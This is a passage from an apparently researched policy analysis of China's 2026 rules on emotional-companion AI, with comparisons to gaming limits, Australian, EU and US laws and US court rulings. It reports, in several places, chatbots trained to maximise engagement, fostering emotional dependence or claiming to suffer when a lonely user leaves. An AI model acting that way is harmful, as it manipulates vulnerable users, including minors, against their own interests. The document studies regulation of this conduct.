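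The text of Article 18 supports 杨. In City-Yuwa's translation, one sentence requires providers to remind users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction that the replies come from AI. The next sentence requires a reminder about time for every two hours of continuous use, with no condition about dependence. The CAC's draft of December 2025 also supports this reading, because it put the two reminders in separate articles and applied the one about time to all users. The final text moved them into the same paragraph, which probably caused the confusion.

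Someone who chats without a break from 20:00 to 01:00 should therefore see a reminder at about 22:00 and another at about midnight, and is free to ignore both. The Measures don't define "continuous". If a ten-minute break resets the timer, a person could spend six hours with a chatbot in an evening and see no reminder.

The reminder would also miss many people whose use is short but troubling. Even the most dependent people in the trial by MIT and OpenAI averaged under half an hour a day, so they would rarely have seen it. The separate duty to act on signs of dependence matters more for users like these. But that duty begins only when the provider notices the signs, so a company that looks less carefully will have to act less often. Article 10 limits this loophole by requiring providers to be able to warn users about excessive dependence.

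### Minors and other vulnerable users

杨 reports a 2025 survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center of more than 8,500 minors. Over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they "only want to chat with AI" and not with real people. If both figures are shares of everyone surveyed, and only AI users gave the second answer, about a third of young users said this. That seems too high for a settled preference. Some may have been describing how they feel on a bad day, so the survey is better evidence that many minors find AI easier to talk to than that a fifth no longer want to talk to people.

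The Measures treat minors differently by age and by the type of relationship the service simulates.

| User's age | Virtual partner or relative | Other companion services |
|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | Not allowed | Allowed with a parent's or guardian's consent |
| 14 to 17 | Not allowed | Allowed without that consent |
| 18 and over | Allowed | Allowed |

The ban extends to other "virtual intimate relationships", which the Measures do not define. The term clearly includes a virtual girlfriend and excludes a virtual swimming coach. It might or might not include a character that presents itself as a 15-year-old's best friend, remembers every secret and is always available. If it does not, the teenager may use the character without asking a parent.

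Providers must also take effective steps to identify minors. When they identify one, they must switch the account to minor mode or take other measures that state rules allow, and give the user a way to appeal. Minor mode must offer time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

The rules set no fixed number of hours and no night-time ban. A family can choose a limit of 20 minutes or four hours, or leave the setting off. This avoids a fixed hour like the one for gaming, which suits some households badly, but it relies on parents to use the controls. Most parents do not regularly use the general minor mode on phones and apps.

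A child who registers with a parent's identity will look like an adult to a chatbot company, as they would to a game company. However, children talk to chatbots about homework, teachers and birthdays, which gives the chatbot company evidence of their age that a game company usually lacks. Using that evidence means analysing private conversations, including those of parents who mention their children's homework.

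Providers must give older users guidance on healthy use, show them the risks prominently and respond to their requests for help. Dong and Wang object that the Measures identify vulnerable people by age alone, leaving out adults with mental illness or learning disabilities. They propose a risk assessment before anyone starts a customised romantic companion or immersive role-play, similar to the checks financial firms make before selling risky products. They accept that this would involve very sensitive data, and say companies should use the results to adjust the service rather than to turn people away. The proposal addresses a gap, since a lonely 30-year-old with depression may be at greater risk than a sociable 75-year-old. But people could lie on a questionnaire, and some would rather not tell a chatbot company about their mental health.

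### Assessments, app stores and fines

Regardless of how many users it has, a provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches a companion service or adds companion features, and send the report to the provincial office of the CAC. It must also carry out an assessment if the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, if there is a major technical change, or if a security risk could affect the public interest.

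The assessment covers emergency procedures, training data, complaints and protection for minors and older people. It also covers the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. These figures give officials regular information about engagement, which the public registry of recommendation algorithms does not. But the Measures do not require companies to find out how many users want to stop and can't.

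Provincial officials review the reports every year and can inspect a company in person if it has not done the assessment. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment and filing, and refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Some companion products may also need an expert ethics review before launch, under separate rules from 2026. 段 and colleagues explain that companies may skip the expert review if another approval process already covers ethics.

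If no higher-ranking law sets a penalty, officials can first warn the company, order it to correct the problem and have it suspend new registrations. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan when a breach endangers people's lives or health and causes harm. The maximum is only about $30,000, so losing the service or its place in app stores is the greater threat, as it is under the algorithm provisions.

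Singer and Sheehan report that TC260, the CAC's standards committee, invited proposals for an accompanying technical standard while the Measures were still a draft. In July 2026, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Economic Information Daily that supporting standards needed further work. Companies therefore had to start looking for "excessive dependence" with no threshold for it in the Measures.

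### How the draft changed

The final text has a narrower scope than the draft and requires companies to monitor their users less closely. It is stricter in other respects, especially in its rules on minors.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with task services excluded |
| Watching users | Assess users' emotions and dependence | Identify safety risks and respond to signs of dependence |
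| Threats of suicide | A person takes over the chat and contacts the family | The provider intervenes and contacts the family |
| Emergency contacts | Minors and older users | All users |
| Two-hour reminder | Take a break | Pay attention to time |
| Easy exit | Emotional companionship services only | All covered services |
| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services only under 14 |
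| Simulated relatives for older users | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The change to the rule on training data probably matters most to companies. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that nearly all consumer AI products in China train on users' conversations unless the user opts out. Requiring separate consent from each user would have made this data almost impossible to obtain. Singer and Sheehan predicted that the CAC would soften or drop the requirement, and the final version applies only to conversations containing sensitive personal information.

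Sensitive data probably includes an account of someone's depression but not a record that the person sent another message within a minute. A company can therefore still collect the kind of data used to train a chatbot to keep people talking.

Having a person take over a conversation about suicide would have been costly, and the scholar Jeremy Daum, cited by Singer and Sheehan, warned that a stranger's sudden appearance in a chat the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. Another deletion received less notice. The draft required providers that found a major safety risk in a *user* to restrict or stop the service and report to the authorities. The final article covers major risks in the *service* and contains no duty to report.

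The draft also let guardians demand the deletion of a minor's chat history. Geopolitechs gave the hypothetical example of a 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years and whose parent has the record erased. The final text omits this power, but a teenager whose companion is a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend now loses access to the companion itself, even if the parents approve.

### Which duties are old and which are new

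Some duties extend China's gaming rules, others come from its rules on algorithms and AI, and some have no close precedent in either. Article 26 cites the 2022 algorithm provisions. The links to the gaming rules are less explicit and rest mainly on similar wording and methods.

| Duty | Main origin | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Identify minors | Gaming rules | No set method or mandatory hours |
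| Minor mode and spending controls | Gaming rules and minor mode for phones | Parents can also block characters |
| Reminders about time | 2007 anti-fatigue system | Every two hours, for adults as well |
| No aim of inducing addiction | Algorithm provisions | Adds dependence and replacing social contact |
| Algorithm filing and safety assessments | Algorithm provisions | Adds thresholds for user numbers |
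| AI labels, training data checks and app-store checks | Rules on deep synthesis and generative AI | Applied to companions |
| No excessive catering that induces dependence | New | |
| No virtual partners or relatives for minors | New | |
| Contact with family in a crisis | New | |
| Prompt exit from a conversation | New | Resembles the right to switch off recommendations |

The CAC left out the two strongest parts of the gaming system, the fixed hour of play and the central identity check. A fixed hour would be awkward for products that people also use for work and study, and it would conflict with the government's wish to expand companion AI. Most of the new duties concern what the chatbot does in a conversation. They could reduce dependence among people who never chat for long, which a time limit cannot do, but officials will find them harder to check.

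### An assistant that someone treats as a friend

杨 describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She also asks an AI assistant on her phone about diabetes, blood-pressure pills and her clivia's yellow leaves. Her children cannot always be with her, and she feels more at ease with the speaker around. Article 2 excludes question-answering software from the rules, but for Chen this software is also company.

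Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, proposed a test for such cases while the Measures were in draft. As Singer and Sheehan summarise it, a conversation is an emotional interaction if it meets at least two of three criteria:

- The AI has an emotion-recognition capability, and it is active.
- What the AI recognises affects its replies.
- The AI shows a "structured empathetic style".

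None of these depends on how the user feels. An assistant that tells Chen to water her clivia less meets none of them, even if she is very fond of the assistant.

Suppose a widower uses the same assistant for recipes, and types one evening that the flat feels empty. The assistant replies that this sounds painful, asks about his wife and suggests that he phone his son. The style is probably empathetic enough to meet the third criterion. The result then depends on what counts as emotion recognition, because a language model can detect sadness in his words without a separate feature for it.

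| Criterion | Language model's own inference counts | Only a separate feature counts |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition is active | Met | Not met |
| It affects the reply | Met | Not met |
| Structured empathetic style | Probably met | Probably met |
| Emotional interaction? | Yes | No |

The first interpretation makes more sense, since the widower gets the same reply either way. But it would classify almost any modern assistant as emotionally interactive whenever a user is sad. The word "continuing", which the CAC added after Hong made the proposal, keeps the scope narrower. It excludes a single sympathetic reply but very likely covers a similar conversation every night for three months. The Measures set no cut-off between the two.

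Dong and Wang suggest looking at four things: whether the exchanges continue over time, whether the system adapts to the particular user, whether it goes beyond the task to comfort the user, and whether the service mainly exists to build a relationship. Not all four have to be present. If the assistant remembers earlier evenings, the widower's case has the first three. Yet their proposed definition would cover only services with an emotional relationship as a main function or feature. Companies would find that easier to follow, but it would probably leave out a general assistant and so fail to protect the widower.

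The final text probably covers the widower's nightly conversations but not Chen's questions. However, the MIT and OpenAI trial also linked heavier use to dependence among people assigned impersonal topics, so any test based on empathy will miss some dependent users.

Some of the duties also apply before any conversation starts. An assistant can begin showing reminders once a conversation turns emotional, but by then it is too late for the provider to do a safety assessment before launch or collect an emergency contact at registration. A company that expects some users to befriend its assistant must either meet these duties for everyone or try to keep the assistant from becoming a companion.

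### What companies did

China's largest AI companies removed companion services from their chatbots. Sixth Tone reports that Tencent removed Yuanbao's on 30 June 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance withdrew theirs from Qwen and Doubao on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect. Alibaba closed Qwen's service at once, while ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, another of its apps, before permanently deleting the data.

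The features let users design their own AI characters, including romantic partners, fictional characters and recreations of people who had died. Each character had its own personality and conversation history, according to 杨. The general assistants remained available, so someone who lost a character on Doubao could still confide in its general assistant.

The Measures ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, so the companies went further than the rules required when they withdrew them from adults. They may have doubted they could tell which users were under 18. Removing the characters also makes it easier to argue that the remaining product is a work assistant outside the scope of the Measures.

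Sixth Tone reports that companies had begun to tighten control of their AI companions before the Measures, mainly because of sexual content. MiniMax, an AI developer, withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores in 2023 because of pornographic content. In June 2025 the Shanghai office of the CAC summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a role-play app, over suggestive content that harmed minors. Dong and Wang cite Chinese media reports from the same month that AI chat apps had led a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrist. The new rules on dependence therefore do not fully explain the withdrawals.

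Many users moved to other apps instead of giving up AI companions. The operators of several other chatbot apps reported an influx from Doubao and Qwen, and began to require identity checks before use. After the gaming cap, some children switched to video apps that it did not cover, but the chatbot users mostly moved between services that the same Measures cover. A dedicated companion app is easier for officials to recognise as covered than a feature inside a general assistant. It also depends more on people coming back for company, so its owner has a stronger reason to optimise for engagement.

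The safety assessments should show whether people who moved now spend more or less time with companions, if companies report new arrivals' time separately. The identity checks will not stop a 13-year-old who registers with a parent's details from having a virtual boyfriend.

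## Comparable laws in democracies and what courts allow

Democracies have tried most of the measures China uses, but usually one at a time. South Korea banned children's online gaming at night, Australia set a minimum age for social media accounts, the European Union and California regulate feeds, and some US states regulate companion AI. Courts have upheld some of these laws and blocked parts of others.

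### South Korea's night-time ban

From November 2011, South Korea barred companies from providing online games to anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. The ban did not apply to most phone games.

Game companies and digital content associations challenged South Korea's late-night gaming ban in the Constitutional Court. *Status and Problems of Online Game Regulations for Juvenile Protection* (2015) reports that critics said the ban infringed teenagers' freedom to play, companies' freedom to do business and parents' right to bring up their children. The court upheld the ban in April 2014 by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that people find online games hard to stop playing and that the state may protect children's health. It considered the burden small because the ban covered only six hours of the night and applied only to under-16s. Global Voices' *South Korea's late night gaming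 ban for kids ruled constitutional* (2014) reports that people mocked the decision online.

Later studies found little benefit. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018) used national surveys of school students from 2011 to 2015 to compare students young enough to be covered by the ban with older ones. Internet use fell more in the younger group in 2012, but the difference did not last. Lee, Kim and Hong (2017) estimated that the ban lengthened sleep by about a minute and a half.

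Even with such a small average, a few children could still have gained a worthwhile amount of sleep. If one student in 40 slept for an hour after midnight instead of playing, average sleep would rise by a minute and a half. The surveys also measured all internet use, not just gaming, during years when many teenagers got their first smartphone.

The National Assembly voted to repeal the ban on 11 November 2021, according to Ungovr's *South Korea*. By then teenagers played mainly on phones, and the government wanted to leave the decision to families. Because of the ban, Microsoft had restricted its game accounts in South Korea to adults instead of building a night-time block for one country, which made Minecraft adults-only there. A separate law, still in force, lets parents ask game companies to limit when their children play.

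### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Parents cannot consent to an exception. Children and parents face no penalty, but a platform that systematically fails to comply risks a fine of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about US$35 million). In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

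*Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta removed 1,536,000 accounts belonging to under-16s from Facebook and Instagram in the first year of the ban. The number of children affected is smaller, because many had an account on both services and some opened a new one after losing the first.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has better evidence from a survey of children aged 10 to 15. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that the follow-up covered 803 children. The subtraction in the last row of the table assumes that everyone with an account also used it.

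| Children aged 10 to 15 | November–December 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used one without an account of their own | 33.5% | 39.4% |

About a fifth of the children with accounts no longer had one, but overall use fell by only a twentieth. More than half of the fall in account-holding was offset by use without an account. Children can watch many videos without logging in, or borrow someone else's login, and the law does not forbid either. A child who watches logged out probably gets a less personalised feed, which may make it easier to stop, but also loses any parental controls attached to the account.

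Most under-16s who had accounts before the ban had kept them or opened new ones, which eSafety blames on the platforms' weak age checks. The survey has no comparison group, and children had more reason to hide an account after December. Still, eSafety is unlikely to have chosen these figures to make the ban look successful.

The first figures cover only about four months, and platforms have since tightened their checks. Meta says it has improved the AI it uses to detect young users and made it harder for them to sign up again (Smalley, 2026, *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million*). eSafety is still investigating whether Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat comply. Legal challenges to the law were due to be heard in November 2026. Dozens of countries have adopted similar bans or begun work on them.

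### The EU's case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess the risks their design creates, under Article 34, and to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, under Article 35. Both articles protect adults as well as children. The DSA contains no age limit or hour cap.

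The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The first, in February, concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticises the company for disregarding signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Findings on the protection of minors followed in July.

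The third set, in November, concerned "rabbit holes", where watching one video about sadness or body image leads to more and more of them. A Commission official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). Officials believed it was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world. China's campaign of 2024 and 2025 had already targeted repetitive feeds, though it led to no known fines.

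The Commission can win by showing that a company failed to study an obvious risk properly or chose weak remedies. This is easier than proving that a feed induces addiction, which Chinese officials would have to do under their algorithm provisions.

TikTok's screen-time tools, for example, let users set limits and see reminders. The Commission considers these tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. It also considers parental controls ineffective because they require time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change how it recommends content. The criticism of the screen-time tools would also apply to a chatbot that shows a reminder every few hours but lets the user continue with one tap.

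None of these findings is final. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of the parent company's worldwide turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be about $11 billion, roughly 800,000 times the largest fine under China's algorithm provisions. Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings also matter for other large platforms with similar feeds.

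The DSA's duties for online platforms fit companion chatbots poorly, because the DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, and a conversation with a chatbot is private. The EU's AI Act is more relevant. It bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age or disability, to distort behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. A chatbot that claims to suffer when a lonely teenager says goodbye might break this rule, but someone would have to prove both the distortion and the harm.

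### Feed laws in California and New York

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) defines an "addictive feed" as one that uses information about the user or their device to select or rank what other users have posted. Platforms may not give such a feed to a minor unless a parent consents.

Unless a parent changes the settings, the platform must switch off personalisation for a 14-year-old and limit the feed to an hour a day. The child can use that hour at any time, unlike the fixed hour in China, and a parent can change the limit. The child can still search for a video or follow its creator.

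Platforms must currently apply these rules only to users they know are minors. From 1 January 2027, they must apply them to every user they have not reasonably determined to be an adult. The state's attorney general must write regulations on how platforms determine this.

On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, AB 1709. It requires platforms either to stop offering under-16s features such as infinite scroll and autoplay or to bar under-16s, CalMatters reports. The bill began as a complete ban on social media for that age group, according to EPIC (2026), a digital rights organisation that lobbied to change it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, also a digital rights group, argued that the law still amounts to a ban because it defines addictive features so broadly. Meta, TikTok and Google have sued to block it, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif.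 Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*.

New York passed a law on addictive feeds in 2024. It bars platforms from showing personalised feeds to under-18s, and from sending them notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent consents. These restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules. Her office published a draft in September 2025.

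California's SB 976 does not reach a chatbot's replies, because its definition covers only media that users have generated or shared.

### Companion AI in the United States

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. For users of any age, companies must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer people at risk to crisis services. Annual reports to the state begin on 1 July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*.

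People harmed by a breach can sue the company, whereas the Chinese measures leave enforcement to officials. A family can sue without persuading a regulator to act, but it has to find a lawyer and prove the harm.

An earlier version of SB 243 came closer to regulating engagement optimisation. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The remaining three-hour reminder is even looser than China's two-hour one.

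California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. CalMatters reports that the measure limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face liability.

OpenAI supported the law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed the bill unless legislators made it less prescriptive, and a group representing start-ups said it would impose disproportionate costs on small companies. The start-up group may be right, since a company with a large safety team can absorb costs that a small rival cannot.

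New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, has a shorter list of duties but covers adults too. Companies must remind every user that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues. Companies also need a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

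At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in September 2025, ordering seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how their companion products affect children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC can demand such internal information without first accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry could reveal what companies train their chatbots to maximise. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which proposed banning AI companions for minors and checking the age of all users.

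Character.AI imposed its own limits before any law required them. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, and capped it at two hours a day until then. The company was facing lawsuits, including one from the mother of a Florida boy who died by suicide after what she described as an abusive relationship with a chatbot (Fortune, 2025).

Lawsuits have also put pressure on social media companies. In June 2026 a Los Angeles judge upheld a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google in favour of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Two months later Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a case brought by a coalition of states. It also agreed to limit "likes" on minors' accounts and stop sending them notifications during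 school hours.

### How American judges test these laws

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits only what government may do about speech, so Character.AI's voluntary ban on minors raises no constitutional question.

When a company challenges a law, a judge first asks whether it restricts speech. If it does, the judge then asks whether the law targets speech because of its content. A law that does usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that it has a compelling aim and has chosen the least restrictive way to achieve it. A law that restricts speech without regard to content faces intermediate scrutiny, under which it must serve an important aim without burdening much more speech than necessary.

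*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) established that video games are speech. California had banned the sale of violent games to minors, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban 7–2. The studies California relied on showed only correlations between violent games and aggression, and the effects were small and similar to those of cartoons. The majority also objected that the state was imposing its own view of what parents ought to want.

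Neither China's fixed hour nor South Korea's night ban singles out violent games, so *Brown* does not settle whether an American version would be constitutional. A judge might apply intermediate scrutiny to a limit on all online games. Even then, the government would have to justify stopping every minor from playing for most of the week, including those who have no gaming problem and whose parents approve, and the mixed evidence on whether China's caps worked would not help its case.

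In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to see this material and the burden on adults was incidental. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny. The decision makes age checks easier to defend, but this is clear only for material that the state may keep from minors. Most of what a chatbot writes, such as help with algebra, is not in that category.

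The appeal court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, considered SB 976 in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, had asked it to block several provisions. Judge Nelson's opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) reached different results for each:

- The court did not block the limits on personalised feeds. Whether a feed is speech depends on how its algorithm works, and NetChoice had supplied too little information about its members' feeds.
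- It blocked the rule that hid the number of likes from minors. A like count is a particular message, so strict scrutiny applied, and California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead.
- It allowed the rule that makes minors' accounts private by default, which applies whatever the minor posts.
- It declined to rule on age checks, because California had not yet said what they would involve.

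A lower court had already blocked limits on notifications and a requirement that each service publish how many minors use it. California did not appeal either decision.

The opinion also gives a reason not to copy China's wording. NetChoice argued that "addictive feed" was too vague to be lawful, but the judges disagreed because the act defines the term by what the software does. They added that a law that simply banned "addictive" algorithms might well be too vague. China's algorithm provisions ban them without defining "addictive", and its 2026 measures leave "emotional dependence" undefined too.

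The ruling on feeds was about missing evidence, so Meta, TikTok and Google sued individually. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila again refused to block the feed rules, this time because the companies were unlikely to prove that their personalised feeds are speech. His *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) distinguishes moderating content from personalising it. It treats removing posts about self-harm as a value judgement, and showing cat videos to someone who watches them as only a prediction of behaviour. Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026) quotes Davila as calling such a feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

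Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, argues that the decision harms platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content they enjoy. The mirror comparison is also too simple, because a platform chooses how much weight to give predicted viewing time, so the feed reflects the company's aims as well as the user's interests. But wanting people to watch for longer is a commercial aim, not a message, so the flaw in the comparison does not necessarily mean the companies' argument succeeds.

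Later in August the judge refused to suspend the feed rules while the companies appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). California can therefore enforce a one-hour default limit on minors' feeds for now, but the Ninth Circuit could reverse the decision.

### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The mirror argument is harder to apply to a chatbot, which produces its own sentences. The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over the Florida boy's death. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She accepted, however, that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review her ruling.

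Whether a company has a speech right in its chatbot's replies is still very open. The company could argue that it shapes the chatbot's character and values through training, much as an editor shapes a magazine. But a chatbot trained to keep people talking resembles a feed that responds only to behaviour. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit called AI "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own". Even if the company has no speech right in the replies, adults may have a speech right to read them.

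Another federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a platform that contributes more content of its own is expected to get less protection from Section 230 but more from the First Amendment. The law firm thinks Davila's decision casts doubt on this, because a platform might lose both protections. That outcome would threaten chatbot companies most, since their software writes the replies itself.

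Requiring reminders is probably legally safer than limiting conversation. American courts usually accept a duty to state plain facts about a product, and "this is an AI" is one. Health warnings are more contentious. California will require social media apps to tell minors that social media has not been proven safe, when they open the app and again after three hours of use, according to JURIST's *California governor signs law requiring social media to put health warning labels*. Companies could argue that the warning is a disputed opinion they should not have to publish.

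The table sets out where these cases leave each mechanism in the United States.

| Mechanism | For minors | For adults |
|---|---|---|
| Hour cap that parents cannot lift | Open, but *Brown* counts against it | Open, and harder to defend |
| One-hour default on feeds that parents can lift | Enforceable in California during appeals | Open |
| No personalised feed without parental consent | Enforceable in California during appeals | Does not apply |
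| Hidden like counts | Blocked | Open, but the same objection applies |
| Limits on notifications | Blocked in California | Open |
| Private accounts by default | Allowed | Open |
| Age checks for pornography | Allowed | Allowed, so adults must pass them |
| Age checks for feeds or chatbots | Open | Open |
| Reminders that a chatbot is an AI | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Limits on what a chatbot may say | Open | Open, and harder to defend |
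| Lawsuits over harmful design | Allowed in several cases | Open |

"Blocked" here means that a judge has stopped enforcement while the case continues, not that the Supreme Court has ruled. Meta's settlement partly replaces two of the blocked rules by limiting likes and notifications for minors, which the state probably could not have required by law.

### Proportionality in Europe and South Korea

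European judges also protect speech and business. They ask whether a law has a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive for the benefit. They do not first sort the law into a category that largely decides the result.

California's rule on hiding like counts failed largely because the court treated the counts as speech. A European court would probably give that point little weight and instead weigh the harm the counts do to teenagers against what anyone loses when they are hidden. A government with decent evidence would have a fair chance of winning.

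This approach leaves more room for restrictions on minors, including age limits and perhaps a night-time ban. An hour cap on adults would still be very hard to defend, because a government could first try changing the design or giving people better tools to limit themselves. The TikTok case tests how far regulators can go in requiring design changes, and the changes the Commission wants would affect adults' feeds too.

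South Korea's Constitutional Court uses a similar test, and its judges have reached opposite conclusions with it. On 27 November 2025 a majority upheld the law that requires online game players to verify their identity. Open Net Korea's *Minors' Digital Rights Trapped in State Paternalism* (2026), a critical account by a digital rights group, describes both sides. The majority reasoned that companies cannot apply age limits without knowing players' ages, and that a single check at registration, which collects little information, is not a substantial barrier.

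The dissenting judges doubted that excessive gaming directly causes the harms people blame on it. They also thought identity checks could make players feel watched, exclude people without accepted identification and expose personal data to leaks. They suggested milder alternatives, such as confirming only a player's name and age, or requiring full checks only for games that clearly need them.

The majority's argument has a practical weakness. A single check at registration is a light burden, but many Chinese children pass it by using a parent's details. A court that accepted that check as proportionate might not accept the repeated face scans needed to catch those children.

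## Which mechanisms could constrain engagement-optimised AI in a democracy

Anyone who argues from China's rules on games and feeds to a rule on AI in a democracy needs five premises:

1. Harm: AI optimised for engagement causes compulsive use or emotional dependence.
2. Effect: the mechanism changes the behaviour of the people at risk.
3. Benefit: the change is good for them.
4. Fit: the mechanism can work on AI.
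5. Legitimacy: a liberal state may use it.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. If each premise is 80% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Those odds may justify a measure that burdens people little and that a government can easily withdraw, but they hardly justify one that takes something from millions of contented users every week.

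Chinese research on gaming provides evidence about effect and benefit, mainly for hour caps and the identity checks used to enforce them. The 2021 cap probably reduced gaming modestly among children who played a moderate amount, but no study has clearly shown that it improved grades or health. The 2026 measures on emotional AI are relevant to fit, but they have been in force for less than five months. On legitimacy, China's experience mostly offers a practical warning that families readily evade a rule they consider unreasonable.

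Research on games cannot show that chatbots do harm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on AI companions mixed. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that lawmakers need empirical evidence because the debate revolves around anecdotes and high-profile incidents (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). Legislators have not waited for that evidence, and the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in US states this year, 16 of them signed into law.

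Some mechanisms depend less than others on the premise that optimising for engagement causes harm. A ban on a training method makes sense only if the method does damage, but someone who wants to spend less time with a chatbot can use a time limit whatever caused the habit.

### Eight mechanisms compared

These are rough verdicts on the four premises that differ from one mechanism to the next.

| Mechanism | Effect | Benefit | Fit with AI | Legitimacy |
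|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour cap | Modest for average players, unknown for the heaviest | None clearly shown | Poor | Doubtful for minors, very weak for adults |
| Identity check | None alone, but makes age rules possible | None alone | Good for online services | Disputed |
| Break reminder | Very small | Little evidence | Good | Strong |
| Easy exit | Small but direct | Likely | Good | Strong |
| No romantic roles for minors | Untested | Untested | Fair | Good case, open in US courts |
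| No training for time spent | Plausible, untested | Plausible, untested | Fair, but needs inspection | Good case, open in US courts |
| Filing and audit | Indirect | Indirect | Good, with errors | Strong |
| Self-set limit | Moderate among adults who want one | Modest | Good | Strong |

A uniform hour cap suits social media poorly because overuse varies widely from person to person. The Hamilton Project reports that in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day to social media use for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. A cap tight enough to help the heavier overusers would also take away time that other people don't regret.

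Hour caps also suit AI less well than they suit games. A two-hour limit would stop a student revising for an exam but would not affect anyone who becomes dependent while using AI for much less time.

Identity checks only help a government enforce rules that depend on age, and children could evade them by using someone else's details, as they do in games, or by running a downloaded model. Reminders, easy exits and limits on training can apply to users of every age, so they don't need identity checks.

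### Reminders and easy exits

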